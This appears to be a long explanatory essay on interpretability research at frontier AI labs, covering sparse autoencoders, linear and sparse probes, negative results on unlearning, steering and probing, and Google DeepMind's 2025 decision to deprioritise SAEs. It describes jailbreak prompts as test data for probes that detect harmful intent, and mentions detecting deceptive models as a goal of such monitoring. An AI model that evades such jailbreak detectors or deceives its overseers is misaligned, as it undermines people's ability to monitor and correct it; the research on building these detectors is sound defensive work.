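# How frontier AI labs revised their interpretability research after outside criticism

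## What interpretability teams do and how influence on them can be judged

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which are called frontier labs because they train the most capable AI models, all have teams that do this for language models. Between 2023 and 2026, outside researchers published negative results and criticisms of this work. Over the same years, the labs dropped some lines of research, took up others, added comparisons with simpler methods and released tools. This timing is weaker evidence of the critics' influence than it looks, because the labs' own researchers also had doubts, and some of them helped write the criticism.

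Interpretability teams have practical aims. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in untested situations. For several years, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI put much of their interpretability effort into one tool, the sparse autoencoder. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to do basic science on sparse autoencoders and to scale them to larger models. Anthropic built them for its Claude models, and OpenAI built one with 16 million units for GPT-4. Most of the later disputes are about sparse autoencoders.

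### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons, each a single number among a network's activations, are the obvious thing to study, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a very small language model, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they can infer little about what the model is processing from knowing that one is active.

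The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a concept or property that a model represents in its activations. Each feature would correspond to a direction, which is a particular combination of neurons, rather than to a single neuron. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

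Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can make use of this. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

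This packing causes interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours in two dimensions as its illustration. For example, red could have the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Text that mentions only red then produces the activation (1, 0). We read off a colour by multiplying the activation by that colour's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. Red reads 1, while green and blue read −0.5. A ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, removes the two false readings. But text that mentions both red and green produces (0.5, 0.87), so red and green each read only 0.5. Text that mentions all three colours produces (0, 0), so every colour reads 0.

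So the scheme works only for features that rarely occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are well suited to superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks to real ones. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that is either on or off and four features, A to D, that never occur together and each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for either A or B, the network always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours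 the ambiguous neuron, even though there is no superposition. The Anthropic team had tried to build models with clean neurons from the start, and gave up the approach partly for this reason.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions and few are active at once, a second network might recover them from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Write x for the activation vector, the list of numbers at one point in the model. The encoder turns it into latents, the units of the autoencoder:

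z = ReLU(Wx + b)

The decoder turns the latents back into an approximation of the activation:

x′ = Dz + c

Here W and D are matrices of weights, and b and c are constant offsets. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the full set of latents with their directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all four quantities to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activations:

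loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values times a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents, but a count does not change smoothly, so training cannot follow its slope. The network could also reduce the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking every latent and lengthening every column of D to match. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues prevent this in the usual way, by holding each column at length one.

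The loss does not measure whether a latent is meaningful. Researchers hope that a latent which helps to reconstruct activations sparsely will correspond to one feature, and early results gave some support for this. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the places where the latent was active and 98% of those where it was strongly active. The most similar single neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

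They also tested whether the latent affected what the model wrote. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, fixed the latent at its highest observed value, and found that the continuations fitted their interpretation of it as an Arabic-script feature. This is a form of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, so that x becomes x + αd, where d is a direction and α sets the strength. The direction can come from a dictionary, but subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another often gives a usable one with almost no computation.

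### Two probes on one prompt

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects whether a prompt has some property, such as harmful intent, directly from the model's activations. It computes a score v·x + a, where x is the activations, v contains one weight per activation and a is a constant, and classifies the prompt as having the property if the score is above zero. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, commonly by logistic regression. A sparse probe works the same way but uses a few SAE latents instead of the raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) choose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, from dictionaries of up to a million.

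The colour model is small enough to run both by hand. In this example, the dictionary has the three colour directions in both encoder and decoder, every entry of b is −0.1, and c is zero. The task is to decide whether a prompt is about traffic. "Why are tomatoes red?" produces the activation (0.9, −0.4). The red latent is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the ReLU sets the other two to zero because their inputs are negative. The reconstruction is (0.8, 0), the squared error is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17, and with λ at 0.1 the loss is 0.17 + 0.08 = 0.25. "Why are stop signs red?" produces the activation (0.9, 0.4) and the same latents. The linear probe has weights (0, 1) and no constant, and the sparse probe subtracts 0.5 from the red latent.

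| Prompt | Activation | Latents (red, green, blue) | Linear probe | Sparse probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why are tomatoes red? | (0.9, −0.4) | (0.8, 0, 0) | −0.4: not traffic | 0.3: traffic |
| Why are stop signs red? | (0.9, 0.4) | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.4: traffic | 0.3: traffic |

The sparse probe misclassifies the tomato prompt. Changing its threshold does not help, because both prompts have the same latents and so get the same answer. The dictionary has latents for colours but lacks the one for traffic that the task requires.

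I have rigged the example, of course, and a dictionary with a traffic latent would have drawn level.

A sparse probe with one latent could not have outperformed linear probes, because a linear probe can reproduce any classification it makes. The sparse probe classifies an input x as positive when its latent exceeds some threshold t ≥ 0. The latent is ReLU(w·x + b), where w is its row of W, so it exceeds t exactly when w·x + b > t, which is a linear probe's decision rule.

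With several latents the proof no longer holds. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that a probe on SAE latents can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can, which is a fair rule of thumb but not strictly true. If one latent captures the positive part of a coordinate and another captures the negative part, they add up to its absolute value. A threshold on that sum picks out both ends of a line, which no linear probe can do. A looser argument is that the encoder computes the latents from the activations, so it can lose information but not add any. Given plenty of labelled examples that resemble the test data, a linear probe can find any linear signal in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues accordingly called it unsurprising that sparse probes did worse under such conditions.

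Sparse probes should help most under harder conditions, when examples are few, labels are wrong, or the test data differ in kind from the training data (an out-of-distribution test). A linear probe with thousands of weights may fit accidental patterns in its training set. Restricting the probe to a few meaningful latents reduces this risk, provided that the latents represent what they seem to represent.

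### Baselines and reconstruction error

A baseline is a simpler or established method that a new method must beat to show that it is useful. If a sparse probe labels 95% of prompts correctly, that result means little until someone has trained a linear probe on the same prompts with the same care. Sharkey and colleagues put fair comparison with relevant baselines, on real tasks not chosen to favor the method, at the top of their standards of evidence, and noted that such comparisons were still uncommon. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later set out a working rule of starting with the simplest methods and designing new ones only once the baselines have failed.

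Researchers can disagree about what to conclude when an interpretability method loses to a baseline. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, counts a linear probe as a non-interpretability method when its user wants only the classification and doesn't use the direction the probe learned. On that view, when an SAE loses to such a probe, the result is evidence that interpretability as a whole is less needed than people thought, and only partly evidence against SAEs. This matters for judging a lab's response, because dropping SAEs is very different from dropping interpretability.

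For some years researchers mostly compared SAEs with other SAEs, usually by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. With the tomato prompt, the squared error is only about 18% of the activation's squared length, yet the reconstruction loses the one coordinate that the task needed. This can happen because squared error favors dictionaries that capture what is large and common, regardless of what a user later wants to know.

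Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations whose true directions were known. They built the 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents each. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as happens in real text, all four reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them frequent ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all directions were equally common. The failure therefore depends on the SAE's design.

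The same researchers then used real language models to compare ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values or held close to them. The constrained versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated ratings of interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model. One version was not fully random, since each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees during training. Even so, these scores barely distinguish a trained SAE from a nearly random one, so a good score is not enough to validate a trained SAE.

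The reconstructions were not especially good at the largest scale either. Sharkey and colleagues report that when reconstructions from OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary replaced GPT-4's activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Six questions for each case

A lab that changes its research after a criticism may have done so because of the criticism or for its own reasons. Six questions help to distinguish these cases.

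1. Did the criticism come first? The study by Korznikov and colleagues appeared in February 2026. However strong it is, it played no part in Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritise SAE research, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced in March 2025. Dates can also mislead the other way, since lab staff may know of a result months before its publication.

2. Were its authors independent of the lab? If a lab's own staff shaped a study, it is partly a record of the lab's thinking and only partly a pressure on it.

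3. Does the change match the criticism? Evidence that latents make poor classifiers is a good reason to stop building classifiers from them. It is a weaker reason to stop using them to form hypotheses about a model, and no reason to release a new visualisation tool. A close match in content is hard to put down to coincidence.

4. What reason did the lab state? The people who made a decision know most about it, and they have reputations to look after. A team that names a critic's result as a reason gives better evidence than one that speaks of the general mood of the field. Silence counts for little, because projects often end without any public explanation.

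5. Had the lab voiced the doubt earlier? Kantamneni and Engels wrote in a forum post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already written in 2024 that SAEs can score well on the standard metrics and still fail to be useful, and Bricken and colleagues had admitted in 2023 that they had looked for a satisfactory measure of success and not found one. On this point the critics were repeating something that two of the labs had published.

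6. Did other labs that faced the same evidence react alike? Published criticism reaches all three labs at once. If only one of them changes course, the criticism was not enough by itself, and something about that lab's people or aims must have mattered. If all three do, the criticism may be the cause, but so may the shared experience of working with the same disappointing tool.

The answers can conflict. A criticism may come before a change and match it closely, yet contain nothing new to the lab. It can still lead the lab to decide sooner, or give doubters on the team an experiment they lacked. But that is a smaller influence than changing the lab's mind, and the lab's earlier statements are the best way to tell the two apart.

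### How far outside is "outside"?

The question about independence needs the most care because the field is small and its institutions overlap. Korznikov and colleagues are among the more independent critics. Their paper lists affiliations with Russian universities and institutes and none with a frontier lab, although they worked on models that Google and Meta had released. Christopher Potts of Stanford University is slightly closer to the labs. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written for a meeting that Anthropic organised with Goodfire, an interpretability company, Potts (2025) wrote that the field had not come close to making AI safer so far.

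The SAE-probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues had still closer ties to Google DeepMind. Its two lead authors were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and did the work in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), an independent programme that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, mentored them. The paper lists him as its primary senior author, who provided "leadership, direction, and advice throughout", and credits his DeepMind colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan with advice and mentorship. Both men also signed Google DeepMind's announcement of March 2025. Describing the study as outside criticism that influenced the lab would omit that two of the people it influenced had helped to produce it.

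The distinction between labs and outside critics does not apply to the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which makes a long list of objections to sparse dictionaries. Its authors include staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as academics and independent researchers. Ideas have also moved from outside researchers into the labs. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that researchers elsewhere had been investigating sparse autoencoders independently before Anthropic published its results.

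None of this makes the findings less reliable. Rajamanoharan had spent much of 2024 designing better SAEs, and a negative result from someone who had worked that hard on a method is, if anything, easier to believe. Shared authorship weakens only the inference that the criticism caused the lab to change its plans, since the same people's doubts may have led to both.

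## The negative results published before DeepMind's decision

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised SAE research in March 2025, it cited its own probing test and three other studies in which SAEs had done poorly at removing knowledge from a model, steering it and classifying its inputs. Smith and colleagues called these studies "parallel external work", but members of their own team had co-written two of them. The third, from Stanford University, had no DeepMind author.

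### Removing dangerous knowledge

The first study, from October 2024, was about unlearning, which means removing one body of knowledge from a model and leaving the rest intact. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon. They worked with two small Google models, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B, and tested them on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 questions for Gemma 2B.

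They looked for latents that were often active on hazardous biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia. Whenever one of these became active, they replaced its value with a fixed negative number, which pushed the model's activations away from that latent's direction. Simply setting the latent to zero had no noticeable effect. For example, one latent in the older model responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. With this latent at zero, the model still answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats correctly, with a probability above 99%. At about −20, it gave a wrong answer with similarly high probability. The model's score on unrelated questions had not dropped even at −30.

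This promising result involved only one latent and one question. For the main comparison, the researchers changed 10, 20 or 50 latents at once in the newer model. Their baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains part of a model to distort its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on ordinary text. The two methods lowered the hazardous-biology score by similar amounts. The SAE method did more damage to the model's answers on subjects such as history and geography, but less to its prediction of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the SAE method's side effects were similar to RMU's or larger, and that the method would need a large change to succeed.

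In one control experiment, the researchers still used the chosen latents to detect biology, but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen latents. This worked much worse in the newer model but just as well in the older one. The older model's result raises a further doubt, because it suggests that the dictionary was useful in that model only for detecting biology, and that once biology was detected, almost any large push would spoil the answer.

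The test also overstates how much knowledge both methods removed. The older model could answer 39 of its 172 questions correctly without seeing the question, whatever the order of the answer choices, so some of what the methods removed was skill at guessing. RMU is also a low standard for comparison. Farrell and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered much of the supposedly erased knowledge by removing a single direction from the retrained model's activations. The SAE method leaves the knowledge in the weights too.

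Their set-up became one of the tests in SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. In March 2025, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* gave a more favourable assessment of the technique.

Farrell and Lau did the work in MATS, the mentoring programme that also hosted the SAE-probing study. The paper lists no affiliations and gives a personal email address for its third author, Arthur Conmy, but he was very probably already at DeepMind. Earlier that year he had co-written DeepMind's papers on gated SAEs and on Gemma Scope, the set of open dictionaries that DeepMind had released two months before. He also signed the March 2025 announcement, so at least one of the people behind DeepMind's decision had known of this result for five months.

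### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. The benchmark covers 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of the latents in Gemma Scope. This choice of concepts should have favoured SAEs, because every concept was supposed to have its own latent.

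For each concept, the other methods could learn from 144 labelled texts, half of which expressed it. The detection test included hard cases, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense. Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a method scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

For steering, they had the model follow everyday instructions while each method tried to bring in the concept. A language model then gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

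score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A method therefore gets nothing for a fluent answer that leaves out the concept, or for one that repeats the concept and ignores the instruction. These are the averages over both models:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
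| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

On detection, most of the SAEs' deficit came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of the latents. When Wu and colleagues ignored these and used labelled texts to find the best latent for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, slightly above the 0.914 of a classifier that only counted words. They acknowledged that the poor results were at least partly due to the descriptions, which often concern individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

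Choosing latents this way did not help with steering. The latent that best detects a concept need not be the one that makes a model write about it. This difference was even clearer for linear probes, which were nearly the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs. So the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", holds for prompting and difference in means, but not for every simple baseline. Difference in means beat SAEs by only a small amount in absolute terms, as both scored low on a scale that runs to 2. Prompting beat nearly every method that worked on activations by a large margin.

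AxBench is the most independent of the three studies. Seven of its eight authors, including Christopher Potts, were at Stanford, and the eighth, Atticus Geiger, was at the research group Pr(AI)²R. They thank Neel Nanda of DeepMind for suggestions on selecting latents, which makes it harder to argue that they used SAEs incompetently. They did have an interest in the outcome, because they invented ReFT-r1.

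### The reply to AxBench

The most direct reply came in May 2026, more than a year after DeepMind's decision. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents and descriptions. Using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic, they looked for latents whose activity predicted a tag such as "baseball". They dropped rare tags, as well as latents with little estimated effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

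Steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents worked about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored roughly 0.6 on that model. SAEs had scored less than 0.2 in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, and it also improved on the new concepts, perhaps because the tags were simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions.

This shows that some latents steer well and that better selection can find them. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with their selected latents under Neuronpedia's original descriptions, these still did better than randomly chosen latents, so easier labels don't fully explain the gain.

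But they did not rerun AxBench under the same conditions. They used different layers, sparser dictionaries and different concepts, and they kept the best matches, whereas AxBench had sampled from the whole list. They took the LoRA scores from AxBench, whose concepts were harder. If simpler concepts helped prompting, they might also have helped LoRA and difference in means. They also suggest that AxBench applied a single steering strength to all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept.

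The reply therefore weakens the claim that SAEs are bad at steering in general, but the practical conclusion mostly stands. Someone who wants a model to write about baseball should still ask for that in the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this, and describe steering with latents as a form of controlled damage to the model. They see its main value in research, as a way to check whether a latent's label is accurate.

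### Probing under difficult conditions

The third study, from February 2025, was the broadest. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope and repeated the central tests on a Llama model with another group's dictionaries.

"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested whether practitioners would get better results if they could also use probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For each of 113 tasks, the researchers trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks. They chose the one that did best on validation data, which was held back from training, and measured its AUC on a separate test set. Then they repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates and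 counted the difference between the two test scores as the gain from SAEs. With plenty of clean data, they ended up choosing an SAE probe on 14 of the tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

They then turned to four harder conditions:

- Scarce data: they trained on as few as two examples.
- Class imbalance: they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Someone looking for a rare behaviour would have very few positives.
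- Label noise: they flipped up to half of the training labels, as if some of the people who supplied them had answered at random.
- Shifted data: on eight tasks, they tested the probes on a different kind of prompt from the training data, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

In the noise and shifted-data conditions, validation data would have been a poor guide to the test set, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful gain at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise, and they did worse than logistic regression on shifted data.

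One failure on shifted data involved a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent was easy to interpret, but it represented the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room, so being interpretable did not help it generalise.

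Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found no significant improvement in probing with the newer designs. Rajamanoharan was lead author on the papers that introduced two of the eight.

### How a favourable result turned negative

A few months earlier, the study's two lead authors had published nearly the opposite conclusion. In a forum post based on a two-week project with about 60 datasets, they reported that SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. With very noisy labels, the probes beat the baselines on more than 60% of the datasets. They called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

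Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win". They reported repeatedly finding an advantage for SAEs that disappeared when they tried harder to find a strong baseline.

Some of the SAE probes' wins on noisy data came from choosing the winner by test score. Even if several probes are equally good, one will have the highest test score by luck. When the researchers chose a method from validation data alone, as a real user must, they could not reliably tell when the SAE probe was the better choice.

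The most interesting part of the post had been about finding faults in datasets. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, the latent that best separated the two was mostly responding to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about style. The authors thought only SAEs could have revealed this. Nanda then suggested running an ordinary logistic regression probe over a large sample of general text to see where it responded most strongly, and that probe also responded to punctuation.

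The last advantage to shrink involved probes that use every token of a prompt. (A token is a word or part of one, and the main experiments used only the last.) Taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines were still reading only the last token. So the authors gave them an attention probe, which computes

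score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The probe learns q, which determines each token's weight, and v, which does the classifying. With this baseline included, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The researchers suspect that a similar weakness affected a 2024 Anthropic study, which had reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset.

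One positive result held up, on a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A single latent's predictions often differed from the labels, and about a quarter of the labels were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. Logistic regression could also find many of the suspicious sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled ones, probably because it had too little freedom to learn the errors. Kantamneni and Engels also found it much easier in practice to look up latents on Neuronpedia than to reach the same insights with baselines.

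The study's ties to DeepMind went beyond mentoring, because Nanda had proposed the original project and suggested one of the checks that undid its favourable results. Kantamneni and colleagues later presented the peer-reviewed paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

### What the tests left out

One reader of the *Takeaways* post objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse than the baselines. Even if a dictionary contained every feature the model represents, with no reconstruction error, the model might not represent, say, logical entailment as a feature at the layer under study. Or the property might be a combination of hundreds of features, too many for a probe restricted to 128 latents. In both cases, a linear probe could do reasonably well by adding up many weak clues. The same reader thought it unfair to use one layer for every task, since the authors had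 picked the layer that suited the baselines best. Another commenter agreed in principle but doubted that it made much difference.

The objection is a good one, and part of it also applies to the other two studies. All three started from something the researchers already wanted to find, remove or produce. SAEs are supposed to be most useful when nobody knows what to look for, and none of the studies measured that directly. One reply was that the results matter little to people who want SAEs only for discovery, but that many had hoped for more. If latents capture the model's concepts faithfully but people need different ones, SAEs are still much less useful in practice.

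The three results are also less independent than they look. All of them relied heavily on Gemma Scope, so a fault in its SAEs could have caused all three failures. Kantamneni and colleagues also ran tests on Llama, which reduces this worry for probing, and Farrell and colleagues trained their own SAE for the older Gemma model. But the AxBench results for SAEs depend entirely on Gemma Scope.

### Doubts that insiders and outsiders had already published together

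*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, appeared in January 2025, the same month as AxBench. Besides the large reconstruction errors, it criticized dictionaries for being expensive to train, for assuming that features are directions, and for breaking down a model's activations without explaining the mechanisms that produce them. Two months later, Smith and colleagues referred readers to this part of the review when explaining their own pessimism. They also pointed out that a latent's weak activations often do not seem to fit its meaning, and that latents can show feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stays inactive on cases that a more specific latent has taken over.

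Lee Sharkey, the lead author of this list, had co-written one of the 2023 papers that first applied SAEs to language models. His co-authors included Geiger from the AxBench team, Max Tegmark from the probing study, and Conmy and Nanda, who both signed DeepMind's announcement in March. The list of SAE defects was published in January, before the probing study came out.

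## Google DeepMind deprioritises sparse autoencoders, March 2025

In April 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and study their basic science. Within a year, the team had dropped both as priorities. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why on 26 March 2025 in a forum post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Most of their reasons came from practical tests, including one of the team's own, in which a much simpler method worked better than SAEs.

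### Early doubts and growing investment

Some of the team's early results were mixed. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) summarised several small studies that the team had not thought ready for a paper. In one, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda compared SAEs with existing steering vectors for GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. A single SAE latent for anger steered the model better than the existing anger vector, but the SAE's reconstruction of the existing wedding vector steered slightly worse than the original.

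The team also looked for toy models on which to test SAEs, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. It tried two kinds, but one was very hard to build in a suitable form and the other was too simple to stand in for a language model. So the team already knew in spring 2024 that it had no direct way to check whether its dictionaries were right.

It still invested more. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) listed interpretability among the wider safety team's three "big bets" and wrote that its interpretability researchers had lately "focused deeply" on SAEs. By then those researchers had published two new SAE designs and the Gemma Scope dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, an invited talk at that year's NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Nanda (2024) set out to assess how well SAEs worked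 and what their biggest problems were.

### Why the team chose a practical test

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs could ever help with hard problems, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make something possible that was difficult without them. The researchers therefore looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about, that had an objective measure of success, and on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. Even a result slightly below a strong baseline would have encouraged them, provided that the SAE achieved it by a clearly different method.

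The Google DeepMind team settled on detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, including prompts that contain a jailbreak. A jailbreak is wording designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model complied. The important question was whether a detector would still work on jailbreaks that were not in its training data.

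The team expected sparse probes to do better on these new jailbreaks. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that each concept would have its own latent or small group of latents. A sparse probe should then rely on those latents rather than on accidental patterns in the training data.

### The data and the probes

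The researchers built two sets of prompts that differed in their sources, their jailbreaks and how they made harmless prompts look harmful.

| | Training and validation | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four, mostly role-play | Two others |
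| Harmless rewrites | Count the words in a text; ignore one item in a list | Repeat a text in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |
| Number of examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The harmless rewrites kept the alarming text of the original prompt but asked for something innocent, such as counting the words in a dangerous question. A probe that only recognised alarming words would wrongly flag these prompts, and it might miss harmful requests that a jailbreak had disguised. Where jailbreaks came in several strengths, the researchers trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder.

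The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read its activations at layer 20, which gave the most reliable results. Taking the highest value across all the prompt's tokens worked best, but reading only the token that marks the end of the user's turn worked about as well. The team guessed that the model gathers information about the prompt's harmfulness at that token.

The first results for SAEs were disappointing, and the researchers wondered whether the particular SAEs they had used had caused this. Gemma Scope included SAEs for the chat model, but DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations that included the model's replies. The researchers trained new SAEs on conversations from scratch and also fine-tuned the existing ones on new data. Both approaches helped by similar amounts, and the researchers used the fine-tuned SAEs from then on.

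In some runs, the DeepMind team also reset a share of the latents before fine-tuning, in case the old ones were too fixed to learn anything new. In others, they added the prompts from the probing experiment to the fine-tuning data. Neither change significantly affected the probes' performance. The second result is more surprising, because it means that an SAE could train on those prompts and still not represent harmful intent noticeably better.

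### What the probes detected

The researchers measured success by AUROC (also called AUC), where a score of 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set, whose jailbreaks were not in its training data. On that set, it scored the harmless prompt higher in at most about one in a thousand pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt.

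Probes with a single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set, although the best fine-tuned latent came close to the linear probe in some cases. The researchers then tried probes with 2 to 50 latents. They chose the latents either by how much each one's average value differed between harmful and harmless prompts or with a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and the choice of method made little difference. With enough latents, the sparse probes were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse than the linear probe on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Smith and colleagues put the number of latents needed at about 20 in their summary, but write in their detailed results that five or more largely closed the gap.

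Fine-tuning on chat data closed about half of the gap between the sparse probes and the linear probe.

In a further test, the researchers trained an ordinary, non-sparse linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations. If the SAE had preserved everything relevant to harmful intent, this probe would have scored as well as one trained on the originals. The table shows how far its score fell short.

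| SAE | Training set | Test set of the same kind | Out-of-distribution set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

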